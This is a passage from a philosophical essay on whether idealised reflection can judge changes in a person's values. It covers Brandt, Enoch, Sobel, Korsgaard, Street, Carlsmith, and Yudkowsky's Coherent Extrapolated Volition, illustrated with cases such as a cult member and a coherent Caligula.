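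Brandt could reply that his was a reforming definition, which need not preserve every verdict that people gave before. That is a fair answer to Moore, but it leaves the original question open. Suppose a hospital redefined "recovered" as "discharged". Its staff could then measure recovery exactly, but patients would still want to know whether they were well, and they would need a new word to ask. Likewise, anyone who adopts Brandt's definition can still wonder whether to keep a desire that has passed his test. They can either find another word for the old question or stop asking it, and Brandt would need to give them a reason to stop. The claim that they should let his test guide their desires is normative, and the definition cannot support it by itself.

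Brandt could point out that most people want desires that can withstand the facts. This gives them a motive for caring about his test, but only to the extent that they want such desires. The official might prefer a desire for honesty that wouldn't survive thinking about holidays to a desire for money that would.

The particular conditions Brandt chose also express values. His ban on prestige, for example, excludes the authority of a respected elder. Gibbard grew up in an academic family that valued a free and enquiring mind above everything. He told Adler and Weymark that when he taught in Ghana as a young man, the highest values there seemed to be good behaviour and obedience. Adler asked whether fully informed preferences would get around the difference. Gibbard answered that people in Ghana certainly had preferences, but did not seem to have formed them "by free-thinking about what to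 want". These are one visitor's impressions, and he added that plenty of Americans have similar priorities. But a parent who thinks that young people reflect well only under their elders' guidance disagrees with Brandt about how people ought to reflect, and has made no error about psychology.

### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch turned this suspicion into a direct challenge. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles a philosopher to consult the desires people would have under improved conditions instead of the ones they have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

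1. On the theories in question, a person's responses make things good for that person. They do not merely detect what was good already.
2. These theories count only idealised responses, such as the desires of someone with full information.
3. The restriction needs a rationale. Without one, it is an ad hoc repair.
4. The rationale must be compatible with the idea that responses constitute value, since that idea is what makes the theories attractive.
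5. No available rationale meets this requirement.

Most of the argument defends the last premise. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts four rationales that Enoch considers. Enoch calls the first the natural answer and explains it with a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to check that my watch has a charged battery and a clean mechanism, because both make its reading more likely to be right. This is possible because the time does not depend on my watch. If the time were whatever my watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong, and I would have no such reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if Finley's approval is what makes jazz worthwhile, a calm month and full information cannot make the approval more accurate.

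The second rationale is that idealised theories give the right verdicts about cases. They imply that milk is bad for the dehydrated Lonnie, whereas a theory based on his actual desires implies the opposite. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, because one could construct any number of theories that fit our verdicts, and a good theory needs something else in its favour. He also thinks that philosophers would prefer to use actual desires, and turn to idealised ones only because actual desires give the wrong answers. Railton wanted a person's good to suit that person, which here means the actual Lonnie rather than the perfected Lonnie-Plus.

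Lewis suggested a third rationale, which appeals to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desires that result. Enoch accepts this description but explains the practice differently. He thinks people imagine options carefully because they assume, perhaps without noticing and perhaps wrongly, that some options are better than others regardless of what anyone desires, and that careful imagination helps them see which.

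Enoch concedes the fourth. A philosopher may say that ordinary thought about value is partly confused, and propose to keep the useful parts of the practice without the belief in independent values. Enoch admits that his arguments do not damage such a revisionary theory. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered revisions. But all three still have to show that people should adopt their revisions.

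### Whether accuracy is reason enough

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the most obvious rationale. Suppose someone wants to find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. She might have the taster cleanse his palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first. She can do all this without any idea which flavour ought to win. She has good reasons to think that this procedure will let the taster find out what each flavour is like, and those reasons don't depend on pistachio really being better than vanilla.

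Sobel argues that full information has the same purpose in theories of well-being, which is to give people what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of the options before them. As with the watch, there is a fact to get right, but it concerns what a life would be like, not how good it would be. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage she imagines and, in a sense, not the one she would get. A theory that says desires determine what is good for people therefore has its own reason to prefer desires for things as they are. Sobel adds that nobody trying to rig a theory to give convenient answers would choose a test whose results are so hard to know.

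He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. It would be odd for a visitor to a strange town to refuse to ask local people where to eat on the grounds that any desire formed by listening to them would be alien. If I would love butter pecan ice cream on tasting it, it already suits me, even though I don't yet want it. The philosopher Donald Hubin had tried to stay closer to actual desires by counting only intrinsic ones, and Enoch demanded a reason for that restriction too. Sobel concludes that Enoch's default theory must give authority to every desire a person has, including those the person feels alienated from. An addict's craving would then count as much as any other desire, so the theory would do a poor job of ensuring that a person's good is not alien to them.

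Sobel's rationale handles Gibbard's diner better than Brandt's does. A forecast of dinner with friends is about conversation and food, and constant thoughts of intestines would make it a worse forecast, because dinner is not normally like that. But Sobel also requires an accurate understanding of more than how the option feels, and digestion is part of dinner. Somebody has to decide which truths about an option matter to wanting it. Finley's case shows how important this decision can be. The forecast could leave out the company's incentives, because they are not part of what jazz sounds like, but many people would want Finley to know about them before giving Finley's approval any weight.

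Sobel also explains why desires for things as they really are should have more authority. He says that they have a virtue as desires, and that it would be strange to prefer desires that were less responsive to their objects. He is surely right, but this is a judgement about which desires deserve to count. The judgement is modest and widely shared, and it does not presuppose any list of things that are good. If Sobel succeeds, he has answered Enoch's charge that idealising smuggles in independent values. He has not made the choice of conditions a purely psychological matter, but his argument did not require that.

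Enoch was not persuaded, and *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* starts again from the observation that philosophers who reduce normative facts to our responses rarely count all our actual responses. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, contends that both sides overlooked how many purposes idealisation can serve in such a theory. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, Enoch is wrong that idealisation must come from outside the theory, but the usual appeal to full information or full experience may still be a mistake.

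Marko Jurjako answers with an analogy to colour. Even if being red is a matter of how things look to observers, a white wall doesn't turn red under a red lamp, because we can specify the conditions in which looks count. Colours could depend on our responses even though some responses are mistaken. Jurjako also disputes Enoch's claim that people ordinarily assume independent values when they talk about reasons. He thinks they assume only that they can get their reasons wrong, which an idealised standard allows. Both points seem correct. But our reason for judging colours by daylight matters little, whereas the conditions we choose may affect whether a person approves of a whole way of life.

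Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, objects that Sobel's reply covers only what is good for a person and cannot extend to moral or aesthetic value. He takes a more general rationale from Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate responses run into trouble by their own standards, such as garish wallpaper, ill health, broken marriages or neighbours who distrust them. They learn to discount some responses and defer to others, and a point of view is ideal when adopting it most reliably avoids such trouble.

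Kauppinen suggests that different problems call for different points of view. To avoid conflict with other people, we do well to adopt the standpoint of an informed, sympathetic and impartial spectator. To avoid boredom, we do better to rely on an experienced, unprejudiced critic, and to avoid frustrating our own long-term desires, we should consult an adviser who knows them. An entertainer who dresses superbly but mistreats her assistants can be admirable from the critic's standpoint but not from the spectator's. The question "Would Finley's change survive reflection?" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify a standpoint. A critic might welcome Finley's new ear for music, while an adviser might worry about Finley's neglected studies.

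For Kauppinen, once we have identified the trouble, the choice of conditions is largely empirical, because we can observe which habits of reflection help. But the trouble has to be something the person minds. If a member of Elsa's cult no longer minds losing her old friends, then in her own view she has no trouble for reflection to correct. Saying that she ought to mind goes beyond the problems she actually has.

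Some later philosophers have drawn more radical conclusions. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Enoch's article, Stéphane Lemaire (2016) accepts the position Sobel found unattractive, arguing that what is good for people depends strictly on their actual attitudes, though one may still criticise those attitudes. Peter Königs (2022) argues that nobody has satisfactorily stated the idea, to which both Enoch and Sobel had appealed, that a person's good must fit or resonate with the person. If he is right, Enoch cannot use this idea to tie theories to actual desires, and Sobel cannot use it to show that informed desires are close enough to the person.

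### Smith's fully rational self

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He adopted Bernard Williams's requirements that a fully rational person have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. But Smith thought that deliberating correctly included more than Williams had recognised. It also includes trying to find out whether our desires are systematically justifiable, by adding a general desire that would explain and support the specific ones and giving up any specific desires that do not fit it.

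Suppose a woman wants her children, her neighbours and the people at her church to be free from pain. She might notice that a general concern for people would make sense of these desires and extend to strangers. If she came to care about strangers as a result, reasoning would have led her to want something new for its own sake, which Hume thought impossible. Smith's account may also explain the common verdict on Shemmer's example of the man who hates homosexuals. No fact would correct the man's feeling, but it might be an isolated exception to everything else he admires in people, and a more unified set of desires would not include it.

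He could also unify his desires by extending his contempt to everyone who departs from custom. The first revision seems better than the second, but it doesn't obviously make his desires more unified. Whether the standard is empirical therefore depends on what "justifiable" means and whether a psychologist could test for it.

One proposal is to replace justification with coherence and ask only whether a person's desires fit together. Lukas Beck (2023) makes a related suggestion about "preference purification", the attempt by some economists to remove errors from people's preferences. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thinks structural rationality, in contrast to procedural rationality, can make sense of this attempt without supposing that everyone has a perfectly rational agent inside. Structural rationality usually concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, and procedural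 rationality concerns how the person arrives at them. Researchers can look for inconsistent preferences. But Elsa's cult might give her one overriding desire, to do whatever the leader wants, that explains and unifies all her other desires very well, whereas before the cult she probably had the usual mixture of conflicting wants. To say that her new desires cohere but lack justification, we need a standard of justification other than coherence.

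Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, tries more carefully to avoid normative terms. He defines a thing, roughly, as good in relation to someone if they would have some positive motivation towards it after adequately considering enough facts about it. They have considered enough facts when considering more would not change this. To consider facts adequately, they must represent them, draw inferences from them and attend to them. Their consideration is incomplete if one more valid inference, or more time spent attending to a correct piece of information, would change their response.

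This answers the question of how long Finley should reflect. Nobody needs to decide that a month is better than a year, because the right length is however long it takes for further reflection to stop making a difference. That is an empirical matter, though a hard one. But Kelley's definition doesn't help if Finley's attitude never settles, or if it settles differently depending on where the reflection started. A response can also be stable for bad reasons, as the diner's disgust might be.

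Kelley also requires that the inferences affecting the response be valid or "epistemically sound". Logicians can define a valid inference without normative words, as one whose premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. But most reasoning about one's life is not valid in this sense. Finley might infer from three happy weeks that jazz will always be a pleasure. Whether that inference is sound depends on how much confidence three weeks of evidence warrants, and "warrants" is a normative word. Someone could replace it with a statistical rule, but would then have to defend it as a good rule for Finley to follow. But this is a norm about what to believe, not about what to care for. A philosopher could accept it and still hope to explain the value of jazz without presupposing any norms about jazz.

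Shemmer finds a similar dependence inside Railton's theory. Suppose Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, has trained his palate and loves expensive wine. He has to decide whether to recommend it to Lonnie, who could not tell it from a cheap one. To do so, he needs a standard for adjusting his own desires to Lonnie's situation, and information does not provide one. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. This informed self may want his actual self to convert too, and the actual self may reasonably decline. Information can leave more than one change of values open, and the recommendation then has to depend on something else.

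Smith did not claim to define full rationality without normative terms. He believed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind we ordinarily talk about. Nobody can test this claim about convergence until they can say who is fully rational. If two well-informed and coherent people continued to disagree, Smith could conclude either that there are no such reasons or that one of the two had a desire without adequate justification. A psychologist could show that they disagreed, but not which conclusion Smith should draw.

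### A normative standard with an empirical application

These arguments support a mixed view, on which the standard for reflection is normative and its application is empirical. For comparison, a regulator who sets a limit on lead in drinking water has to judge how much risk is acceptable, given the cost of removing more lead. Once the limit is set, a chemist can test whether a sample meets it, and the result doesn't depend on the chemist's opinion of the limit. Similarly, people who want to know whether Finley would endorse the change must first defend some conditions for reflection. Whether Finley would still approve under those conditions is then an empirical question.

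Empirical findings can also be a reason to revise the standard. If representative and unrepresentative vivid pictures swayed people equally, a defender of Brandt's test would have grounds to drop the demand for vividness. But the finding would count against that demand only because we think people's desires should not depend on unrepresentative pictures. Some conditions also require further judgement to apply. Unlike a chemist told to measure lead, an investigator told to exclude "manipulation" has to decide what counts as it, such as whether an advertisement or a sad face does.

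Brandt could accept most of this. He could admit that choosing his definition was a practical decision and add that, once we have made it, every remaining question about a desire's rationality is psychological. Railton and Lewis could say something similar, with their own grounds for the choice. All three must deny that any further fact, beyond the facts about informed desire, makes their definitions correct or incorrect. Sobel can also accept the mixed view if its normative part is little more than a preference for desires formed with an accurate view of their objects.

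The mixed view is natural for someone who believes in independent values, because for them good conditions are those in which people are more likely to notice what matters. But it is hard to know which conditions those are, since checking a method of reflection requires some prior knowledge of what is valuable, and much of that knowledge presumably came from reflection. Gibbard avoids this problem by treating the choice of conditions as an expression of the norms one accepts, though he then has to explain why anyone who accepts different norms should give that choice any weight.

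Philosophers who think that how a change came about is decisive can agree that the standard is normative, but they would apply it to Finley's months on the video site rather than to Finley's imagined later approval. Those who look to each person's own standpoint can also agree, if the norms are Finley's. They must then say what happens when Finley reflects to choose the conditions for reflection, since that reflection also needs conditions.

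## The view that each person's own standpoint sets the test

Suppose the investigator studying Finley lets Finley choose the conditions of reflection. Finley thinks a month away from the video site is long enough, wants to know about the company's incentives, and sees no point in sampling every other kind of music first. On the view that each person's own standpoint sets the test, these conditions are right for Finley because Finley's values support them. No fact independent of those values makes the conditions right, and no norm would require them of someone who cared about different things.

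Philosophers who hold such views usually call themselves constructivists, and many of them take John Rawls's theory of justice as a model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that, for Rawls, the principles of justice are the ones free and equal citizens would agree to if they did not know who they were or what they deeply cared about. Their agreement makes the principles just, so they are not trying to detect a justice that already exists. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics*, extends the idea to reasons in general. She starts from the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already takes some things to be reasons for other things, and rejects the usual description of constructivism as a theory about procedures. This looks like a good answer to Enoch, because anyone who wonders what to do already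 has a standpoint and does not have to justify choosing one, as a philosopher who picks a procedure must.

Constructivists disagree about how much follows from merely having a standpoint. Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) that everyone who reflects is committed to valuing humanity. Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person happens to value, and that none of those reasons need be moral.

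### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard's lectures, published as a book in 1996, begin by asking why people should comply when morality demands something hard of them. An explanation of how they came to have moral beliefs does not answer that question. Korsgaard discusses a view often attributed to the satirist Bernard Mandeville, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She thinks this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, but people who believed it would no longer see why they should give up their heart's desire for the sake of virtue. Similarly, Elsa may know exactly how the cult gave her a taste for jazz and still wonder whether she has any reason to keep it.

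According to Korsgaard, people can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. As long as they keep reflecting, they cannot act on the desire until they have an answer. Other animals do not have this problem, because their attention is fixed on the world and they simply act on their desires. Korsgaard concludes that the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success". A desire gives someone a reason if they endorse acting on it when they reflect.

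The blog post *Christine Korsgaard on Reflection and Reflective Endorsement* notes that Korsgaard's notion of reflection is very similar to the one cognitive scientists use, but not the same. One difference is that Korsgaard is describing a capacity all people have, not how thoughtful they are, so an experiment showing that most people reflect carelessly would not refute her.

Hume also thought that we could reflect on our moral feelings and find them good for us. Korsgaard argues that such a general verdict is not enough. She imagines a lawyer whose client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily suppress it. The thought disgusts her. But she has read Hume and believes that injustice disgusts people only because it usually does harm. This injustice would stay secret and do a lot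 of good. Her disgust seems to her to have no basis in this case, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

The lawyer might naturally conclude that she should do whatever is most useful, but she can also ask why usefulness should move her any more than disgust did. She can ask the same question about each answer she gives. Korsgaard thinks this regress threatens every attempt to explain why we should obey moral demands, and that Immanuel Kant found the way to end it.

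Kant argued that a free will cannot take its principles from anything outside itself, and he counted a person's own desires as outside. But without some principle, the will would have no reason to choose anything. So the only requirement is that a person act on a principle she can treat as a law. Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to show that this requirement has some content. A man may keep his own weapon because he wants it, and he may refuse to return a friend's weapon because the friend has gone mad and might hurt someone. But he may not refuse to return it because he wants it for himself. Wanting a weapon is not wrong, and refusing to return one is not always wrong, so the fault must lie in how the act and the purpose fit together.

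The requirement leaves open whose interests the law should cover. Someone could make it a law to act on whatever desire is strongest at the moment, or to look after only herself. Korsgaard thinks the answer depends on a person's practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She may value herself as a mother, a Catholic or a psychiatrist, and each identity brings obligations. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they mean that they would lose such an identity by doing it.

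If the argument ended here, Elsa's devotion to the cult would pass the test once she valued herself chiefly as a follower of its leader. Korsgaard accepts that practical identities have varied a great deal. For people who thought of themselves as souls in the sight of God, the worst thing they could do was sin, and for people whose identity lay in reputation, it was to lose honour. But she thinks that one identity underlies all the others. A person needs some practical identity because she is a reflective animal who could not otherwise have reasons to act. Once she understands this, she can ask whether it matters that animals like her live up to their identities. If she says no, nothing she values gives her a reason any more. Since she has to act, she must say yes, and so she must value her own humanity.

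Korsgaard illustrates the step with people who criticise liberalism on the grounds that everyone needs ties to a particular community. Someone who argues this way is speaking for all human beings, and so no longer only as a member of his own community. Elsa could likewise notice that she follows the leader partly because people need something to live for. She would then have a reason to object to a cult that values its members only for their usefulness to the leader.

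The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls Kantian constructivism the most ambitious form of the view, and critics doubt that so much can follow from the bare fact that people reflect. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could passively observe what the rest of the person believes and does. He also asks why its decisions must rest on general reasons, and how it works out what those reasons are. Korsgaard can reply that a person cannot live only by observing. Enoch raises the related objection that if being an agent requires valuing humanity, someone could ask why they should be an agent and not a "shmagent", who does much the same things without that commitment. It is not clear that anybody could live as a shmagent. But being unable to stop valuing something, as with an incurable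 craving, does not show that it is valuable.

The argument also has to show that people who value their own humanity must value other people's. Korsgaard admits that consistency does not require this, since an egoist can agree that your humanity gives you reasons but deny that it gives him any. She appeals instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand, and argues that reasons cannot be private either. But an egoist may understand another person's reason without sharing it. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it applies to only a few changes of values. It may rule out devotion to a leader who despises his followers, but it does not help with Daniel's case, since he can value humanity equally well with or without jazz.

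### A coherent Caligula

On Street's theory, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons if they misunderstand the facts or fail to notice that their judgements conflict. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, says the theory is appealing because it is supposed to make no substantive assumptions about what is good and still leave room for people to be mistaken. Greif raises five objections to these supposed strengths.

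The best-known test case is Gibbard's imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to torture people for fun and whose values are perfectly coherent. He knows what torture does to its victims, and nothing else he cares about counts against it. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so. She can add that everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, since those reasons come from their standpoints, not his. Korsgaard, by contrast, holds that he has failed to see what his own humanity commits him to.

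Real people are rarely so coherent, which makes the verdict easier to accept. Shemmer's man who hates homosexuals, for example, may hold other values that count against his hatred. But, as with Smith's demand for unified desires, he could become just as coherent by giving up those values and keeping the hatred.

Street's theory has more trouble with people whose standpoint changes. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. He would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on the Wednesday. In 2009 Street published a defence of this man, on the same grounds as her defence of Caligula. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that he wakes up on Tuesday regretting the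 appointment. Street herself points out that the man's earlier and later stages would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that the Tuesday one suffers.

This man changes his values once a week. On Sunday he has reason to book the operation, and on Tuesday he has reason to cancel it. Each verdict is correct from the standpoint he has at the time, and there is no third standpoint from which to choose between them. The same is true of Elsa before and after she joined the cult. One could judge her change by values she held both before and after, such as a dislike of being deceived, and an investigator could find out whether there are any. But if the cult was thorough there may be very few, and someone still has to explain why those shared values should outrank the ones she held only before or only after.

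Maclure, who defends a version of Street's view, thinks it must also take account of how people developed morality together over history. This is a sensible addition because nobody works out a standpoint alone. It gives critics within a society some common values to appeal to. It helps less when the shared practices are themselves in question, since cult members have shared practices too.

### Intuition against simplicity

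Most people's values are less coherent than Caligula's, so it is unclear what their standpoints support. A person can adjust her general principles and her judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Rawls called this state "reflective equilibrium". She starts with judgements she is confident about, looks for principles that would explain them, and works out what else those principles imply. If an implication seems wrong to her, she can change either the principle or her judgement about the case.

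In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away. Giovanni also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two. He can't consistently keep all three beliefs. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would conclude that there must be a difference after all. Somebody else who started with the same beliefs would stop buying suits, and their beliefs would also end up consistent.

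They differ because they weigh simple principles against ordinary judgments differently. The person who stops buying suits trusts a simple principle that applies to all children equally, even though it conflicts with what nearly everyone does. Giovanni trusts his sense that an ordinary purchase can't be monstrous, so he has to complicate his principles to allow it. Neither can work out how much weight simplicity should get from the instruction to look for equilibrium.

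One suggestion is to give simplicity as much weight in ethics as in subjects where we can check the results. Physicists have often found that simple theories predict better than complicated ones, but that is a good reason to favour simple theories only where there is something to predict. If there are no facts about value apart from what people's standpoints support, a simple set of values cannot be more accurate than a complicated one. Giovanni may still prefer a simple set as a matter of taste. The weight he gives to simplicity is then part of his standpoint, and he could have reason to revise it too.

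### The people we wish we were

People often wish that parts of their own standpoint were different. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) builds such wishes into a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, wanted a goal for a future machine far more intelligent than people, and he did not trust its programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the machine instead work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

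The part about knowing more would correct mistakes like Lonnie's about the milk. The part about wishes would also remove motives that a person wishes not to have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to other people, but he is rationalising his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he hopes, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, properly extrapolated, does not require killing Steve.

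This is close to Lewis's idea that we value what we desire to desire. But Yudkowsky applies the idea to the test as well as to its results, since only the desires Fred would want to count are supposed to count. He also thinks we should not extrapolate people as if they decided everything alone, because they grow up by arguing and living with others.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is high when a person could easily turn out in many different ways. "Muddle" is high when their wants conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When distance is great, the result should serve more as a warning than as an instruction. If our remote descendants would adore cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that is a poor reason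 to fill our lives with it but may be a good reason not to destroy what we have. Between friends, he thinks, we should hardly extrapolate at all. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should not press him further.

That advice works well for Finley but less well for Elsa. Inside the cult, the person she wishes she were is probably a more obedient follower. If her wishes guide the extrapolation from the start, it will take her further into the cult. If she first learns how the leader recruits people, she may come to wish for something else. The outcome can depend on whether the extrapolation applies "knew more" before "the people we wished we were", and Elsa and her family would choose different orders.

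Yudkowsky saw that his test could not choose its own starting point. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he wrote, so the programmers would have to supply an initial procedure, which could then work out what procedure people would prefer. He allowed that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and he accepted this as long as the result was a nice place to live. Someone has to judge whether it is, however, and he considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and accept or reject it. He also saw the danger that a judge might reject a good outcome, as many Americans in 1800 would have rejected the America of 2000 on learning that black and white people could marry.

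### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith had long been drawn to the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. His essay explains why he came to doubt that this could give anyone an authoritative standard. A simple robot might have "make paperclips" written in a slot in its program. We could read its values from the slot, and idealisation would only correct its mistakes about how to achieve them. People have no such slot. Their desires, habits and principles are a tangle, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. The values that result may depend heavily on the procedure used.

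His best example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on her thinks of the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it, she would think that it had opened her eyes. It seems that her idealised self must have read the novel if idealised reflection requires complete information, but perhaps she must not have read it if reflection must exclude brainwashing.

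Asking whether the same method could have made her believe anything at all, as a hypnotist's might, is not a reliable way to detect brainwashing. The test would not count this novel as brainwashing, because the novel's effect depends on what is in it. The test would also wrongly count attachment to a home town, which people form in much the same way wherever they grow up, yet nobody thinks they have been brainwashed.

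The obvious constructivist answer is to let the altruist decide using her current attitudes. She does not want to become an egoist, so her idealised self will not read the book. But she may also think of herself as open-minded and be ashamed to avoid a book because it might persuade her. If her attitudes conflict, they do not determine which procedure to use. She cannot resolve the conflict by reflecting in the best way, since she is unsure which way is best. Carlsmith compares her to a group that cannot agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best system.

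Even if her attitudes agreed, it is unclear why her views about reflection should overrule everything else she cares about. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and wishes she did not. Her wish is also just a desire, and being about another desire does not obviously give it more authority, even though most people hope she will follow it.

A worse problem is that the altruist's present views about reflection would become infallible, because they would determine what counts as a mistake. Some people would choose to lock in their current beliefs early and never hear objections to them, and on this proposal nobody could say that they had chosen badly. But people do not treat their methods of thinking as beyond criticism. If Giovanni found that his way of weighing principles required him to abandon his children, he would take that as a reason to doubt the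 method.

Whether such people would choose differently if they were more idealised depends on how we idealise them, and it is circular to define that as "the way they would choose if they were idealised". We could instead look for a procedure that people would approve of after going through it, but this test is so easy to pass that it rules out very little. The altruist who reads the novel will be glad that her reflection included it, and the altruist who refuses will be glad that hers did not. Carlsmith notes that one could even brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips in such a way that he regarded the brainwashing as enlightenment.

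The remaining option is some mixture. The altruist might begin with her present attitudes and have a wiser version of herself check each step. Carlsmith tried to specify such a process and found that he could always improve on it. He might define what is valuable for him as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. But then he wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or add another set to check the checkers.

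Every inquiry has to stop somewhere, and a scientist can trust a result without endless checks because, like the owner of Enoch's watch, she has something independent of the checking to get right. On the view Carlsmith is examining, if one more round of checking would have changed the outcome, then stopping early has changed what is valuable, and nothing outside the process can justify stopping there. This is Korsgaard's regress again. Her solution may help with the novel, since she would say that the egoist is wrong to treat other people's reasons as no concern of his, but it would not help with two versions of a person who respect other people equally and want different lives.

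### Convergence, vagueness and small steps

The regress would be harmless if further checking eventually stopped making a difference and most reasonable procedures led to much the same values. The altruist could then begin with almost any of them. Whether reflection does converge is partly an empirical question, and experiments on people who reflect give some evidence about it. But no experiment can follow anyone's reflection to the limit, and Carlsmith would guess that people's reflection is fairly sensitive to where it starts. Even if reflection converged perfectly, we would still want to know why. In principle, every route could pass through the same irresistible novel, and the novel might have changed its readers' values without teaching them anything.

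Some philosophers have argued from the possibility of convergence that people should defer to reflection. If the procedures converge, people who stick to their present convictions will miss the answer, and if they don't, no answer is better than any other, so people lose nothing by deferring. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this is true only of people who are still unsure what they value. Someone who already cares deeply about the poor has something to lose if an arbitrary process persuades her to stop. This reply seems right, because the argument assumes that her present values matter only if reflection confirms them, and a constructivist isn't entitled to assume that.

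Carlsmith finds it more reassuring that a vague standard can still be useful. Possible idealised versions of the altruist may disagree about a lot, but probably none of them would devote her life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so she can be confident that those would be mistakes. People who can't agree on a voting system can still agree to reject one under which everybody loses. Similarly, if almost every informed version of Elsa would leave the cult, it doesn't matter much that they would disagree about jazz. But the standard doesn't settle cases like the novel, where people most want its help.

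Another reader suggested that people should idealise themselves in small steps, taking each step only if they approve of it beforehand. The altruist might begin by getting enough sleep, talking to people who disagree with her, and putting off the decision until she is less busy, which would leave her better placed to choose the next step. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable way to proceed. It avoids the easiest kind of self-ratification, because the person gives her approval before the change has affected her. But she can approve of each step without approving of where the steps lead. A person can drift from altruism to egoism through a hundred small changes, each of which seemed harmless when she made it. The reader also thought that the method would soon stop giving easy answers. Once people have dealt with the obvious obstacles to thinking well, they face hard questions about which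 improvements are best, and even the easy steps involve some judgement about value.

### Deciding whom to trust

Carlsmith himself concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing. He argues for this with a puzzle. Suppose that you should do whatever you would do if you were fully informed, and that you are now fully informed. If you ask what you should do, the answer is whatever you would do in this situation. If you then ask what you would do, the answer is that you would try to do what you should. Even with all the information, you can't act until you make up your mind, because the idealised self whose instructions you are waiting for is you.

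Carlsmith thinks that if choice is needed at the end, it is probably needed on the way as well. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to disown such a self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only another fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. The altruist should treat the egoist she would become in the same way. She can listen to her as she might to any well-read stranger, but she doesn't have to obey her.

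On this account, whether a person would endorse the change after reflecting in this way can be an ordinary empirical question, and the answer can be useful advice. But the answer has authority over her only if she gives it authority. This differs from the mixed view, which requires people to defend the conditions of reflection as good ones. Carlsmith's altruist can give reasons for trusting one adviser over another, but she eventually runs out of reasons and has to commit herself.

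Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. He expects a difference, partly because people are not indifferent between the options in the way they are between two identical tins of soup. A more serious worry is that the person choosing is not neutral. Another reader of the essay pointed out that nobody picks their advisers free of all influence. Upbringing shaped the altruist who now distrusts the novel, just as reading it would shape the altruist into someone who praises it.

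Most people can accept that much contingency, but it is harder to accept in Elsa's case. While she is in the cult, she too can consider what she might become if she left, decide that this possible Elsa is a traitor, and commit herself to the leader. Her commitment may be as wholehearted as the altruist's. If we trust the altruist's choice and not Elsa's, the difference must lie in what happened to each of them before choosing, rather than in the act of choosing.

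## The view that the way a change came about decides

Some philosophers judge a change of values by how it came about, not by the values that resulted. This process test seems to suit Elsa's case, because it doesn't rely on opinions the cult gave her. But everyone's values have causes, so the test needs an account of which causes discredit a change. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that "no person is self-made" and asks when the values people find themselves with count as their own.

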